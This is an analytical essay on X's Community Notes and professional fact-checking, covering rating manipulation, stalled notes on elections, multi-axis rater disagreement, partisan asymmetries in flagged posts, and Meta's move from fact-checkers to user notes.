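A false note could pass this way. For example, a post might show a photograph of a flooded railway station, taken this morning. A note says the picture is from 2019 and links to a news story about an earlier flood at the same station. Neither party has a stake in when the picture was taken, the link looks convincing, and few raters open it. All four raters in the worked example would call the note helpful, and it would get the same 0.48 as a true one.

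Such errors may be uncommon. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Allen and colleagues (a different Allen) that found 97% of the COVID-19 and vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. That is encouraging for such a contentious subject, but the accuracy comes from raters who check sources, not from the formula.

A true note can fail if enough people on one side dislike it, which is a particular problem on divisive posts, or if someone campaigns against it. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a post in which the account Shadow of Ezra claimed, without credible evidence, that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin shots. A note refuting the claim reached "helpful" status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it as not helpful, and after about a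 day the note went back to "needs more ratings". The timing does not prove that the appeal caused the change, but the magazine's researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that the algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of genuinely helpful notes.

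An AI developer who wanted to use Community Notes as ground truth should therefore treat notes differently depending on their status. A note rated helpful is reasonable evidence for its claims, especially when one side would prefer them to be false. A note that needs more ratings may be accurate, and training a model to treat it as false would train it to favor whoever objected to the note.

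## Where Community Notes fails to reach agreement

In June 2026, posts on X claimed that a late update of 24,000 votes in the Los Angeles mayoral primary had included none for Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative candidate. The claim was false. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before it updated Pratt's, and someone took a screenshot during that minute. Pratt gained 21,870 votes over the two updates, more than either main rival. The county's records showed this, and the Trump administration's US Attorney in Los Angeles reviewed them and called the claim false.

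DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 proposed notes on 29 of these posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the claim, but X showed none of them. A dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones put nearly all of them in the "No Consensus" group, meaning they had enough ratings but the raters disagreed.

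### How often X shows a note

Most proposed notes never appear, whatever they are about. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025), later updated with data to June 2026, reports that 9.4% of notes had helpful status and 87.1% still needed more ratings. The helpful share has been broadly falling since May 2024. A post is slightly more likely to get a visible note than an individual note is to appear, since a post can attract several notes. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note get a visible one, after an average wait of 26 hours.

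### Elections in 13 countries

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) investigated what X's viewpoint factors represent. They started with the 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings that X had released by March 2025. After dropping notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had rated fewer than ten notes, they re-estimated X's model from the remaining 1.45 million notes and 133 million ratings. Separately, they estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament each account followed, and used an expert survey of parties to turn the results into two scales, one running from left to right and the other measuring hostility to elites and institutions.

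X's data do not identify the raters, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared each note's viewpoint factor with the politics of the person who wrote the post. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a factor on one side of zero, and about 95% of those on posts by Democratic members had a factor on the other. In all 13 countries with enough data, the poster's position on the country's main political divide predicted well which side a note would fall on, with an average score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In some countries, including Japan and Brazil, the divide also reflected attitudes to elites.

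The algorithm finds the most important divide in each country. Because it shows only notes that people on both sides find helpful, it will rarely show a note on the subjects that divide them most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this on four elections, counting notes from a month before each vote to a week after.

| Election | Election notes that X showed | All notes that X showed in the same period |
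|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The right-hand column includes the election notes, so the gap between election notes and other notes is somewhat larger than it looks. X showed 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation.

These rates do not prove that X left more falsehoods uncorrected during elections, because election notes might be worse. Some evidence suggests that the writing matters. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's analysis of notes from September 2025 to March 2026, found that X showed 15.8% of political notes written by AI programs but only 5.7% of those written by people. Raters complained less often that the AI notes were biased or speculative, though the AI programs may also have picked easier posts. In an experiment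 with 432 Americans by Juncosa and colleagues, experts rated notes written by pairs as more helpful than notes written by individuals, but most of the benefit disappeared if the partners knew each other's party.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, started from posts it had judged false, so it didn't have to assess the quality of notes. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 93.1% of the false posts NewsGuard identified about the November midterms had no visible note. Only 13 had one, which implies a sample of about 188. The figure does not separate posts whose proposed notes had stalled from posts for which nobody had proposed a note.

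### A second axis of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether X's single viewpoint factor is enough by refitting the model with two factors for every rater and note, using 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes.

Adding factors to a model never worsens its fit to the ratings it learned from, even if the factors mean nothing. The researchers therefore hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest, and measured how well it predicted the hidden ones. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and the error is a root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.

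| Factors per rater and note | Error on hidden ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

Adding the second factor improved predictions about a quarter as much as adding the first, and adding the third improved them hardly at all. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random and refitted the model, a model with two factors predicted no better than one with none.

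This comparison had to use a smaller dataset than the main analysis because X keeps only its latest data release online, and the number of usable ratings in it fell from 212.9 million to 55.7 million between mid-June and early July 2026. Outsiders can still check X's algorithm, but nobody can now download the ratings behind the main result.

The second factor might have reflected a note's topic instead of its raters' viewpoints. To rule this out, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions from their ratings of notes on eight topics, excluding COVID-19 and Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings of notes on the two excluded topics. The second factor reduced the prediction error by 0.064 for COVID-19 and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first factor did (0.049 and 0.031). Someone's ratings of notes about guns or climate therefore help predict how they will rate notes about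 vaccines, beyond what their position on the main axis predicts.

Andreou and Sirivianos read the first axis as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because of where the topics fall.

| Topic | Notes that X showed | Average distance from the centre, first axis | Average position, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 | −0.06 |
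| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 | −0.20 |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 | −0.19 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 | −0.03 |

Immigration divides raters sharply on the first axis and hardly at all on the second. Notes about Ukraine are only slightly more divisive than notes about technology on the first axis, but they are far from the center on the second, and X shows them much less often than notes about technology.

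"Trust in institutions" is a plausible name for this pattern, but nobody asked the raters whom they trust. The second axis may partly reflect region or language. The factor that predicted ratings of COVID-19 and Ukraine notes also correlated only weakly (0.26) with the second axis of the main analysis, so the cross-topic test supports a second viewpoint but doesn't show that it is trust.

### Notes that divide people by trust

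Andreou and Sirivianos then took the 20% of notes that divided raters least on the left–right axis and sorted them by distance from the centre of the second axis. X shows fewer of the notes far from the centre, but this could be because those notes attract fewer ratings, so the researchers repeated the comparison with different minimum numbers of ratings.

| Minimum ratings per note | X showed, of the fifth nearest the centre | X showed, of the fifth furthest out |
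|---|---|---|
| No extra minimum | 45.8% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 71.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 71.5% | 11.7% |

Even with at least 100 ratings, a note that left-leaning and right-leaning users rate similarly is unlikely to appear if it is far from the center of the second axis.

Andreou and Sirivianos avoid concluding that X's model suppresses good notes because it has too few axes. The notes far out on the second axis had low intercepts (the score that decides a note's status) even in the two-factor model, so X's current rule would reject them either way. Some may simply be less helpful. Neither end of the second axis is the "right" one, so these notes could include attacks on health agencies as well as defences of them.

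Suppose two left-wing and two right-wing people rate a vaccine note that cites a public health agency. On each side, one person trusts the agency and finds the note helpful, and the other does neither. With the global mean at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the approvals and rejections cancel out and the note's intercept is zero. Its left–right factor is also zero, so in the one-factor model the note has middling appeal and no political slant. Adding a second factor for trust in the agency would give the note a value of 0.50 on that factor, because everyone who trusts the agency liked it, but would leave the intercept at zero.

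A second factor could even make the rule stricter. Suppose 200 people rate the note, half left-wing and half right-wing. On each side, 95 trust the agency and like the note, and 5 distrust the agency and dislike the note. The one-factor model gives the note an intercept of (190 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5) / 200.15 = 0.45, which is enough for X to show it. With a second factor, trust explains the ratings almost perfectly and the intercept falls almost to zero, so the ten people who distrust the agency would block the note. X could instead accept agreement across either axis, which would let more notes through, including some that only one party likes. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open.

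This finding matters for disputes over who may judge, which bridging was supposed to avoid because no editor decides which notes appear. Nearly all notes link to a source, and a rater who distrusts the source can reject the note without a view on the fact. If the second axis does measure trust, this problem is largely separate from party politics. An AI developer who hired equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats to label training data could still end up with a panel whose members almost all trust, or almost all distrust, public health agencies.

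Notes can still win agreement when they cite a source that some raters distrust. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that American notes linking to professional fact-checks reached helpful status 21.3% of the time, well above average. For notes by right-leaning authors, the figure was 26.9%. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look wrong, so raters may have found these notes easier to agree on. Still, many raters seem to accept a fact-checker's evidence when it is presented by someone from the side that trusts fact-checkers less.

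### Notes that vanish and the most active raters

Agreement can also collapse after X shows a note. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* tracked 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later lost their helpful status. Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to lose it, and notes on posts about science or the economy were less likely to.

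Once a note appears, many more people see it and rate it. The number of ratings rose by 17% for notes that lasted and by 90% for notes that later vanished. People who usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable, and those who usually disagreed became more hostile. Those who usually disagreed supplied only 8% of the ratings in the hours around a note's appearance, but when the researchers reran the algorithm without their later ratings, the scores of the vanished notes rose the most.

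The researchers conclude that notes vanish more because of polarised rating than because of poor quality. The rerun supports this only weakly, since removing a note's critics usually raises its score whether or not they are right. The early raters may also have been unusually favourable to the note, in which case X showed it too soon and later ratings corrected the mistake. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to check the accuracy of a sample of vanished notes.

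The outcome also depends on a small number of very active people. Nudo and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ten busiest raters, and 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) lost their helpful status. When they removed 10,000 raters, about 0.8% of the total, the set of notes rated not helpful overlapped with the original set by only 69%. Some of these changes may be due to the busiest raters' polarised views, especially as these raters tend to return to the same authors' posts. But each also supplies thousands of ratings, so some notes may have lost their status only because they had fewer ratings left. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much it matters who the removed raters are.

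### Three reasons for silence

"Needs more ratings" is a misleading name for a status that covers several different situations.

Some notes do need more ratings. About 17% of the notes in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data had fewer than five. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite research showing that people are less likely to rate notes on claims that take effort to research, so accurate notes on complicated claims may go unrated while simpler ones are shown. Notes in small languages can also lack ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X showed 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but the typical Greek note had 19 ratings and the typical note overall had 37. After they adjusted for the difference in ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%. Greek notes were less divisive than average on the first axis and more divisive on the second, but most of the shortfall came from a lack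 of ratings.

Other notes have plenty of ratings, but the raters disagree, as in Los Angeles. R Street Institute divided the AI programs' undecided notes into those short of ratings and those a filter had blocked because their support was one-sided. Its figures imply that about 7,000 of some 22,500 were short of ratings and that the filter had blocked the rest, more than two-thirds. This seems inconsistent with the institute's own summary, which blames the backlog mainly on a lack of ratings. The two problems overlap, however, because most people who rate a note have seen the post. If a post circulates on only one side, the other side may never rate its note.

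The third reason is that the model has too few axes. X's algorithm scores one-sided support on the second axis as low general appeal, so its output cannot distinguish a note rejected by people who distrust institutions from one with little appeal to anyone. As the worked example showed, adding a second factor would reveal this difference but would not get the first note published under the present rule.

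### Whether an unpublished note means that a fact is contested

X shows so few notes that the absence of one is weak evidence of anything. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be contested or uncontested. As a rough guide, treat American election notes as typical of contested claims (X shows 6.9%) and scam notes as typical of uncontested ones (39%). If a note goes unpublished, the chance that the claim is contested rises from 50% to only

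0.931 / (0.931 + 0.61) = 60%

If X shows the note, the chance falls to 0.069 / (0.069 + 0.39) = 15%. A published note is therefore much more informative than an unpublished one. The true chance for an unpublished note is probably below 60%, because scams are the easiest topic and X shows fewer notes on most other uncontested subjects.

A note that stalls after hundreds of ratings is better evidence that people disagree, though not necessarily about the fact. In 42% of cases where raters called a human-written note unhelpful, one reason they gave was that the post didn't need a note, according to R Street Institute. A rater might give this reason because the post was a joke or an opinion, or because they didn't want their own side corrected.

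Raters can disagree about the fact itself even when the evidence is clear. The claim about Pratt's votes was contested, but the county's records settled it. DiResta describes the raters' disagreement as a partisan veto over a basic fact-check. That seems right for this case, but a single case chosen for its clarity cannot show how often such vetoes happen. Researchers could find out by having people check a random sample of stalled notes with many ratings against their sources.

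An AI developer who uses this data doesn't have to treat every unpublished note as a sign of doubt. X publishes the ratings and the raters' reasons, which show whether a note lacked ratings, whether its critics all came from one side, and whether they called it incorrect or merely unnecessary. If many critics called it incorrect, the developer should check the sources again. A chatbot has no reason to hedge about whether Pratt received votes in that update, because the county published the count.

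## Why one party is flagged more often: biased judges or unequal sharing

X's data also bear on an older complaint, that fact-checkers find against Republicans much more often than against Democrats. They do, and Community Notes does too. People disagree about the reason. Leaving aside accurate posts that somebody wrongly flags, the number of flags a party collects is

flags = posts × share misleading × chance of a check × chance of an adverse verdict

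If Republicans get twice as many flags as Democrats, they may have posted twice as much or been misleading twice as often. Or checkers may have examined Republicans' misleading posts twice as often (biased claim selection) or been twice as willing to rule against them (biased judging). Several of these can be true at once, and the total number of flags isn't enough to tell which.

### Tallies of PolitiFact's verdicts

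People have been counting PolitiFact's ratings by party almost since it began. The political scientist Eric Ostermeier counted them for Smart Politics (2011), a University of Minnesota blog. PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, gave figures for later years in a book on political lying, according to Harvard Gazette (2024). Two conservative outlets, The Daily Signal and NewsBusters (*PARTISAN TILT*), counted its 2025 ratings.

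| Period | Counted by | Ratings counted | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2010 – January 2011 | Smart Politics | Bottom three of six | 53% of 191 | 25% of 179 |
| 2016–2021 | Adair | False | 55% | 31% |
| January–May 2025 | The Daily Signal | Bottom three of six | 85% of 68 | 39% of 23 |
| June–October 2025 | NewsBusters | Bottom three of six | 84% of 62 | 19% of 21 |

Ostermeier found that 39% of Republican statements received one of the two worst ratings, compared with 12% of Democratic ones, a ratio of about three to one instead of two to one. Lucas Graves, who studies fact-checkers, wrote in Columbia Journalism Review that through 2011 the Washington Post's Fact Checker gave Republican statements its worst rating at twice the rate of Democratic ones.

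None of these figures shows how often each party's politicians are wrong, because PolitiFact does not pick statements at random. Adair said in 2009 that its staff checked things they were curious about and statements they suspected were wrong. Suppose each party makes 1,000 checkable statements, of which 100 are false. An editor who is quicker to doubt Republicans checks 39 of their false statements and 61 true ones, but 12 of the Democrats' false statements and 88 true ones. Even if the editor gets every verdict right, 39% of the checked Republican statements are rated false, against 12% of the Democratic ones, although both parties made false statements at the same rate.

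Ostermeier himself raised the possibility of selection bias. PolitiFact had checked nearly equal numbers of statements from each party, so any such bias would have to lie in which statements it picked. But he did not list any false Democratic statements that it had ignored, and without such a list his count is equally consistent with a difference in honesty between the parties.

PolitiFact has handled the question badly. In 2009 Adair promoted its totals for individual politicians as a kind of batting average, which invites a comparison that the selection method cannot support. In 2012 he told a television caller that he did not keep score between the parties. According to The Bulwark's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Politics*, he admits in his book that this was a lie, because PolitiFact privately tallied its ratings by party. Critics can fairly complain about PolitiFact for this, but it doesn't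 make any of the ratings wrong.

Graves thinks the tallies still have some value. Fact-checkers skip obviously true statements, avoid opinions, and look for claims that stand out, so over time their ratings catch flagrant falsehoods fairly reliably. The first 13 statements by the Republican congresswoman Michele Bachmann that PolitiFact checked were all rated false or worse. It seems reasonable to infer that Bachmann was prone to flagrant falsehoods. The same inference about a party is weaker, because a few such people can change its total a lot.

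PsyPost describes a study that matched 3,532 of PolitiFact's ratings to survey data on how far each issue divided Americans. Conservatives made more false statements than liberals only on highly polarised issues. An editor who was harder on Republicans on every issue would have produced a gap on every issue. But editors may be most partisan on polarised issues, so the study doesn't rule out bias there.

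### Three panels of judges

Researchers can test for biased judging by having different judges rate the same behaviour. Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues did this in a study of Twitter, *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*, published in *Nature* in October 2024. They identified 100,000 people who had used election hashtags in October 2020, then randomly selected 4,500 who had shared #Trump2020 and 4,500 who had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded which news sites each person had linked to in the month before the election. Nine months later, they checked which of these accounts Twitter had suspended.

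Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4. To see whether the groups had behaved differently, the researchers had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, the 20 most shared in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). The Trump group shared about four times as many links to sites rated low-quality as the Biden group did.

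To test the conservative objection that fact-checkers lean left and mark down right-wing sites, the researchers also used ratings from 970 ordinary Americans, balanced by party, and then from only the Republicans among them. If left-wing judges had created the gap, it should have shrunk with the balanced panel and vanished or reversed with the Republican one. With the balanced panel, it was still about fourfold. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* reports that Trump supporters also shared far more links to sites that Republicans themselves distrusted. The ordinary raters gave fairly high marks to the New York Post and the Daily Mail as well as The New York Times, so they were not just deferring to the liberal press. They gave their lowest marks to sites such as Before It's News.

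The Republican panel matters most, because any loyalty its members felt would have worked against the finding. Its ratings make it hard to argue that liberal fact-checkers merely imagined the difference in links. But every panel rated the same 60 sites. If the lists used to fill the "hyper-partisan" and "fake news" categories missed dubious left-wing sites, no panel could have rated those sites poorly. Some raters may also have distrusted sites simply because they had never heard of them.

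A bigger limitation is that nobody checked the articles themselves. In principle, the gap could disappear if Trump supporters had mostly shared true stories from unreliable sites while Biden supporters shared false ones from reliable sites. That seems unlikely, and studies of particular claims have found a gap in the same direction. *Rumors in Retweet* (DeVerna, Guess and colleagues, 2024) examined tweets about the Boston Marathon bombings and the death of the sex trafficker Jeffrey Epstein. Liberals tweeted more about both events, but conservatives were more likely to spread rumours about them. After officials corrected the rumours, liberals spread them less and conservatives spread them more.

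On suspensions, the study shows only that the 4.4 ratio is not by itself evidence of bias. Twitter did not explain why it suspended each account, and a company can be unfair to a group that also breaks the rules more often. Mosleh acknowledges that the data do not rule out bias by the platforms.

### The gap on Community Notes

Community Notes allows a test on individual posts without fact-checkers' verdicts, because ordinary users choose what to flag. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) took English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that called a post misleading, and worked out each poster's party. This left 218,382 notes on posts by 39,140 people. They counted a post as misleading if a note on it reached helpful status, which requires approval from raters who usually disagree.

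| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.50 |
| Proposed notes that became helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.3 |

Contributors proposed about 50% more notes on Republicans' posts than on Democrats', and each of those notes was about 50% more likely to be rated helpful. Republicans' posts therefore received about 2.3 times as many helpful notes (1.50 × 1.54), with the two stages contributing almost equally to the gap. This ratio counts notes, so a post with two helpful notes counts twice.

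Differences in accounts and topics don't explain the gap at the second stage. After Renault and colleagues adjusted for the topic and for the author's verification, followers and number of posts, a note on a Republican's post had 63% higher odds of being rated helpful than a note on a Democrat's, close to the 60% or so implied by the unadjusted figures. Republicans wrote most of the flagged posts on every topic, from 64% on the economy to 82% on health.

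If X simply had more Republicans, it would have more flagged Republican posts. To check, Renault and colleagues collected 474,394 English posts containing the word "the", dated from 2014 to November 2024, and estimated each author's party from the accounts they followed. The Republican share rose considerably after Elon Musk bought Twitter, but Democrats still posted more. Republican posts were therefore flagged at more than 2.3 times the rate of Democratic posts. If Democrats wrote 55% of the posts, for instance, the ratio would be 2.3 × 55/45 = 2.8.

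### Replies that can only shrink the gap

Renault and colleagues had to infer each account's party, and the size of the gap depends on the method. They used two established methods based on whom an account follows. When these gave different results or one gave none, they had a language model read the account's recent posts. The ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.7 with the first method alone, and to 2.1 with the second alone.

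Random errors in labelling party would make a real gap look smaller. If the true split of flagged posts were 70 to 30 and the researchers had mislabelled a tenth of each group, they would have seen 66 to 34, a ratio of 1.9 rather than 2.3. But the language model could also exaggerate the gap by labelling an account Republican because it posts falsehoods popular on the right. The two ratios calculated without the language model are a useful check on this, and both are well above 1.

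Labelling posts by their content gives an even lower ratio. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) used an AI model to classify the politics of each English-language post in its sample. The model labelled 1,360 posts as right-wing and 904 as left-wing, a ratio of 1.5. It could not classify another 691, and the sample was not designed to compare the parties, but the result still suggests treating 2.3 as the top of a range.

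Contributors also choose which posts to flag, and partisans like to flag their opponents. Joe Biden's posts attracted 1,011 proposed notes, of which 13 were rated helpful. Left-leaning contributors could have produced the whole imbalance in proposed notes simply by being more active. If contributors had proposed as many notes on Democrats' posts as on Republicans', and 6.78% had still been rated helpful, Democrats' posts would have received about 8,900 helpful notes instead of 5,911, and the gap would have fallen from 2.3 to 1.54.

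The missing notes would have closed the gap only if 17.6% of them had passed, well above the rate for either party. For that to happen, contributors would have had to overlook Democrats' most clearly misleading posts while writing tens of thousands of notes on less clearly misleading ones. Right-leaning contributors have a strong motive to look for Democrats' most misleading posts, so biased selection probably explains at most part of the gap.

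Some evidence suggests that selection matters. Since July 2024, ordinary X users have been able to request a note on a post. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* cites research showing that these requests disproportionately target Democrats, while the contributors who write notes more often choose Republicans' posts. In *Request a Note*, Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 98,685 English posts with at least five requests each. Just over half had received a note, and the odds of having received one were a little over 11% higher for a strongly Republican author than for a strongly Democratic one. This difference is much smaller than the 1.50 in Renault and colleagues' data.

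However, the 11% difference is what remains after Chuai and colleagues adjusted for factors including how misleading a language model judged the post to be and how often the politicians its author follows have made false statements. If Republicans do share more misinformation, those adjustments would remove much of the real difference. The measure of politicians' false statements also relies on PolitiFact's ratings, so any bias in those ratings would affect it, and the researchers could estimate a party for only 45.8% of the people who wrote the posts. Chuai and colleagues leave open whether the remaining difference comes from biased selection or from Republicans posting more misinformation.

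### Replies that could remove it

The pass rate for notes on Democrats' posts may be low because right-leaning contributors wrote many angry notes that had no chance of passing, rather than because the posts were accurate. Such notes would lower the pass rate without changing the number of helpful notes. If 30,000 of the notes on Democrats' posts were hopeless and Renault and colleagues had left them out, the Democrats' pass rate would rise to 10.3%, practically the same as the Republicans'. But the ratio of notes proposed on Republicans' posts to notes proposed on Democrats' posts would rise from 1.50 to 2.3, so the total gap in helpful notes would be exactly as large as before.

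To explain away the gap, a critic has to argue that misleading Democratic posts went without good notes. Professional fact-checkers could be partly responsible. Community Notes contributors often rely on published fact-checks, so if fact-checkers neglect Democrats' false claims, contributors have to research those claims themselves. The selection bias would then affect Community Notes, even though fact-checkers have no say in which notes appear.

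Attention could have a similar effect. Renault and colleagues compared how much each party posts, but not how many people see the posts. People write notes about posts they have seen, and a note on a popular post collects ratings faster. If Republicans' posts get far more views, they could attract more helpful notes without being misleading more often. The adjustment for followers partly corrects for this at the rating stage, but the study has no correction for it at the proposal stage.

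The raters are the other possible source. Renault and colleagues argue that having too many Democrats among the contributors could not explain the result, because bridging would reduce any imbalance among the helpful notes, and they found a larger one. This is right about one side outvoting the other. It overlooks the fact that the raters also determine where the middle is. The formula that predicts ratings gives the same answer if every rater's viewpoint factor changes by the same amount c, as long as the note intercepts change to match:

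μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n = μ + i_u + (i_n + c × f_n) + (f_u − c) × f_n

The algorithm's penalties on large numbers determine which viewpoint counts as zero, because the ratings alone cannot. These penalties tend to put zero near the middle of the people who happen to be rating. That placement affects which notes X shows, because the decision depends on the note intercept, which is the approval the model expects from a rater at zero.

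Suppose Democratic raters have negative factors. Two notes each have an intercept of 0.38, just below the threshold of 0.40. The note on a Republican's post has a factor of −0.4, and the note on a Democrat's post has a factor of +0.4. If more Democrats join and the zero point of the rater scale moves 0.1 towards their side, the first note's intercept rises to 0.42 and the second's falls to 0.34. X now shows only the note on the Republican's post, although nobody has changed their mind about either note.

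A large enough partisan lean among raters could produce the whole gap in pass rates, but the raters do not seem to lean that far. Nudo and colleagues used the same 218,382 notes to score raters from −1 (always siding with Democrats) to 1 (always siding with Republicans). Raters who had judged at least 30 of the notes averaged −0.08, a very slight Democratic lean. The most active tenth, who supply a disproportionate share of the ratings, leaned Republican.

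Even the slight Democratic lean may not be real, because the score counts approving a note on a Republican's post as siding with Democrats. A neutral rater who approved only the accurate notes, 30 of 60 on Republicans' posts and 15 of 40 on Democrats' posts, would score −0.10, which is on the Democratic side.

The raters' treatment of sources doesn't suggest a left-wing bias either. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) reports that citing a left-leaning source lowered a fact-check's odds of being rated helpful by 3.8%, compared with 1.5% for a right-leaning source.

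Finally, Democratic raters might be less willing than Republican raters to accept corrections of their own side. Because a note needs approval from both sides, this would keep some notes on Democrats' posts from appearing, even if the two sides had equal numbers of raters and the midpoint between them were correctly placed. This difference is doubtful because the most active Republican-leaning raters are highly partisan, but no study here measures it directly.

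Each of these replies could explain some of the gap, and enough of them together could explain all of it. But their effects would have to be large and mostly in the same direction, and the best evidence on the raters points the other way. Renault and colleagues go too far in writing that the asymmetry "cannot be attributed" to biased raters. Still, it is more likely than not that Republicans on X posted more misleading content in this period.

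Unequal sharing does not rule out biased judging by fact-checkers, and recent PolitiFact tallies are far more lopsided than X's Community Notes. NewsBusters counted 52 adverse PolitiFact verdicts on Republicans and 4 on Democrats between June and October 2025, or 13 to 1. PolitiFact says it checks the party in power more often, and Republicans held the White House and Congress, which would account for some of the difference. The two sources also cover different years and different people, since most X users are not politicians. Still, the ratio of 2.3 among X users does not show that 13 to 1 is fair.

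### Other countries and other years

The American pattern does not hold everywhere. SynoSys' *Do Community Notes have a party preference?* analysed almost 9,000 German-language notes from January 2024 to January 2025. Among the German parties, the Greens attracted the most notes, but raters seldom found those notes helpful. Biden's posts also drew many notes but few that were rated helpful. The German notes that X published showed no clear political trend, so bridging does not automatically lead to more published notes against the right.

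Politicians' links show a difference between countries too. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2022) compared the sites linked in 3.4 million tweets by American, German and British politicians from 2016 to early 2022 with NewsGuard's ratings.

| Country | Conservative party | Main rival on the left |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Republicans 3.86% | Democrats 0.43% |
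| Germany | CDU/CSU 0.18% | SPD 0.03% |
| United Kingdom | Conservatives 0.25% | Labour 0.05% |

In the United States, Germany and Britain, a higher share of the conservative party's links went to untrustworthy sites, but German and British conservatives linked to such sites less often than American Democrats did. The Republican share also more than doubled, from 2.4% in 2016–2018 to 5.5% in 2020–2022, while the Democratic share stayed at 0.4%. NewsGuard's staff, who rated the sites, may be biased, but a constant bias against right-wing sites could not by itself cause the Republican share to rise. Lasser and colleagues found a similar rise using a second list of untrustworthy sites.

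So the asymmetry seems specific to one party in one period, not to conservatives in general. Mosleh and colleagues warn that it may look different at other times, and that people who share political content online differ from the rest of the public. Trump supporters had an obvious incentive to share false claims about a stolen election in 2020. Reason suggests that Democrats had a similar one after 2016, when they were looking for excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat. Conservatives may also have shared more misinformation because they saw more of it, particularly from their own leaders.

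### Equal totals and equal error rates

An AI developer will face the same complaint if a chatbot calls more Republican claims false than Democratic ones. It may be tempting to adjust the model until the totals match, but that is the wrong test. Suppose 20% of the Republican posts that users ask about are false, compared with 10% of the Democratic ones, and the model gets 5% of each party's true posts and 5% of its false posts wrong. It will call

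0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23%

of the Republican posts false, and

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14%

of the Democratic ones. The model treats the parties identically. To equalise the totals, the developer would have to make it overlook Republican falsehoods or reject more true statements by Democrats.

The developer should instead compare the model's error rates for each party, meaning how often it calls a true claim false or a false claim true. To measure these, the developer could first have a politically balanced panel check a random sample of each party's posts without seeing who wrote them. Posts with published notes or fact-checks would be unsuitable because bias may have affected which posts were chosen for checking. Random sampling would avoid this, as it would in a test of fact-checkers' choices.

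## Meta's replacement of fact-checkers with user notes

On 7 January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, said it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a video that they have been "too politically biased and have destroyed more trust than they have created". Users would write and rate notes instead, as they do on X.

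### Who did what under the old programme

Facebook started working with fact-checkers in December 2016. Catalanello and Sanders (2025), writing for PolitiFact, one of the original partners, explain that Meta's software looked for suspicious posts, using signals such as how fast a post was spreading and how people were responding. Fact-checkers chose which of these posts to check, investigated them and gave each a rating. Meta then applied a penalty that depended on the rating. It still runs the programme in other countries, and Meta's *How fact-checking works* sets out the consequences there:

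| Rating | Warning notice | Effect on the post's reach |
|---|---|---|
| False or altered | Yes | Large reduction |
| Partly false | Yes | Smaller reduction |
| Missing context | Yes | Meta stops recommending it |
| Satire or true | No | None |

Meta also finds near-identical copies of a post and adds the notice to them. If someone repeatedly shares posts rated false or altered, Meta shows all their posts to fewer people for 90 days, according to its *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*. Facebook had extended this kind of penalty from pages and groups to individual accounts in 2021, according to its *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation*.

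Politicians were exempt. Meta made that rule, and the fact-checkers opposed it.

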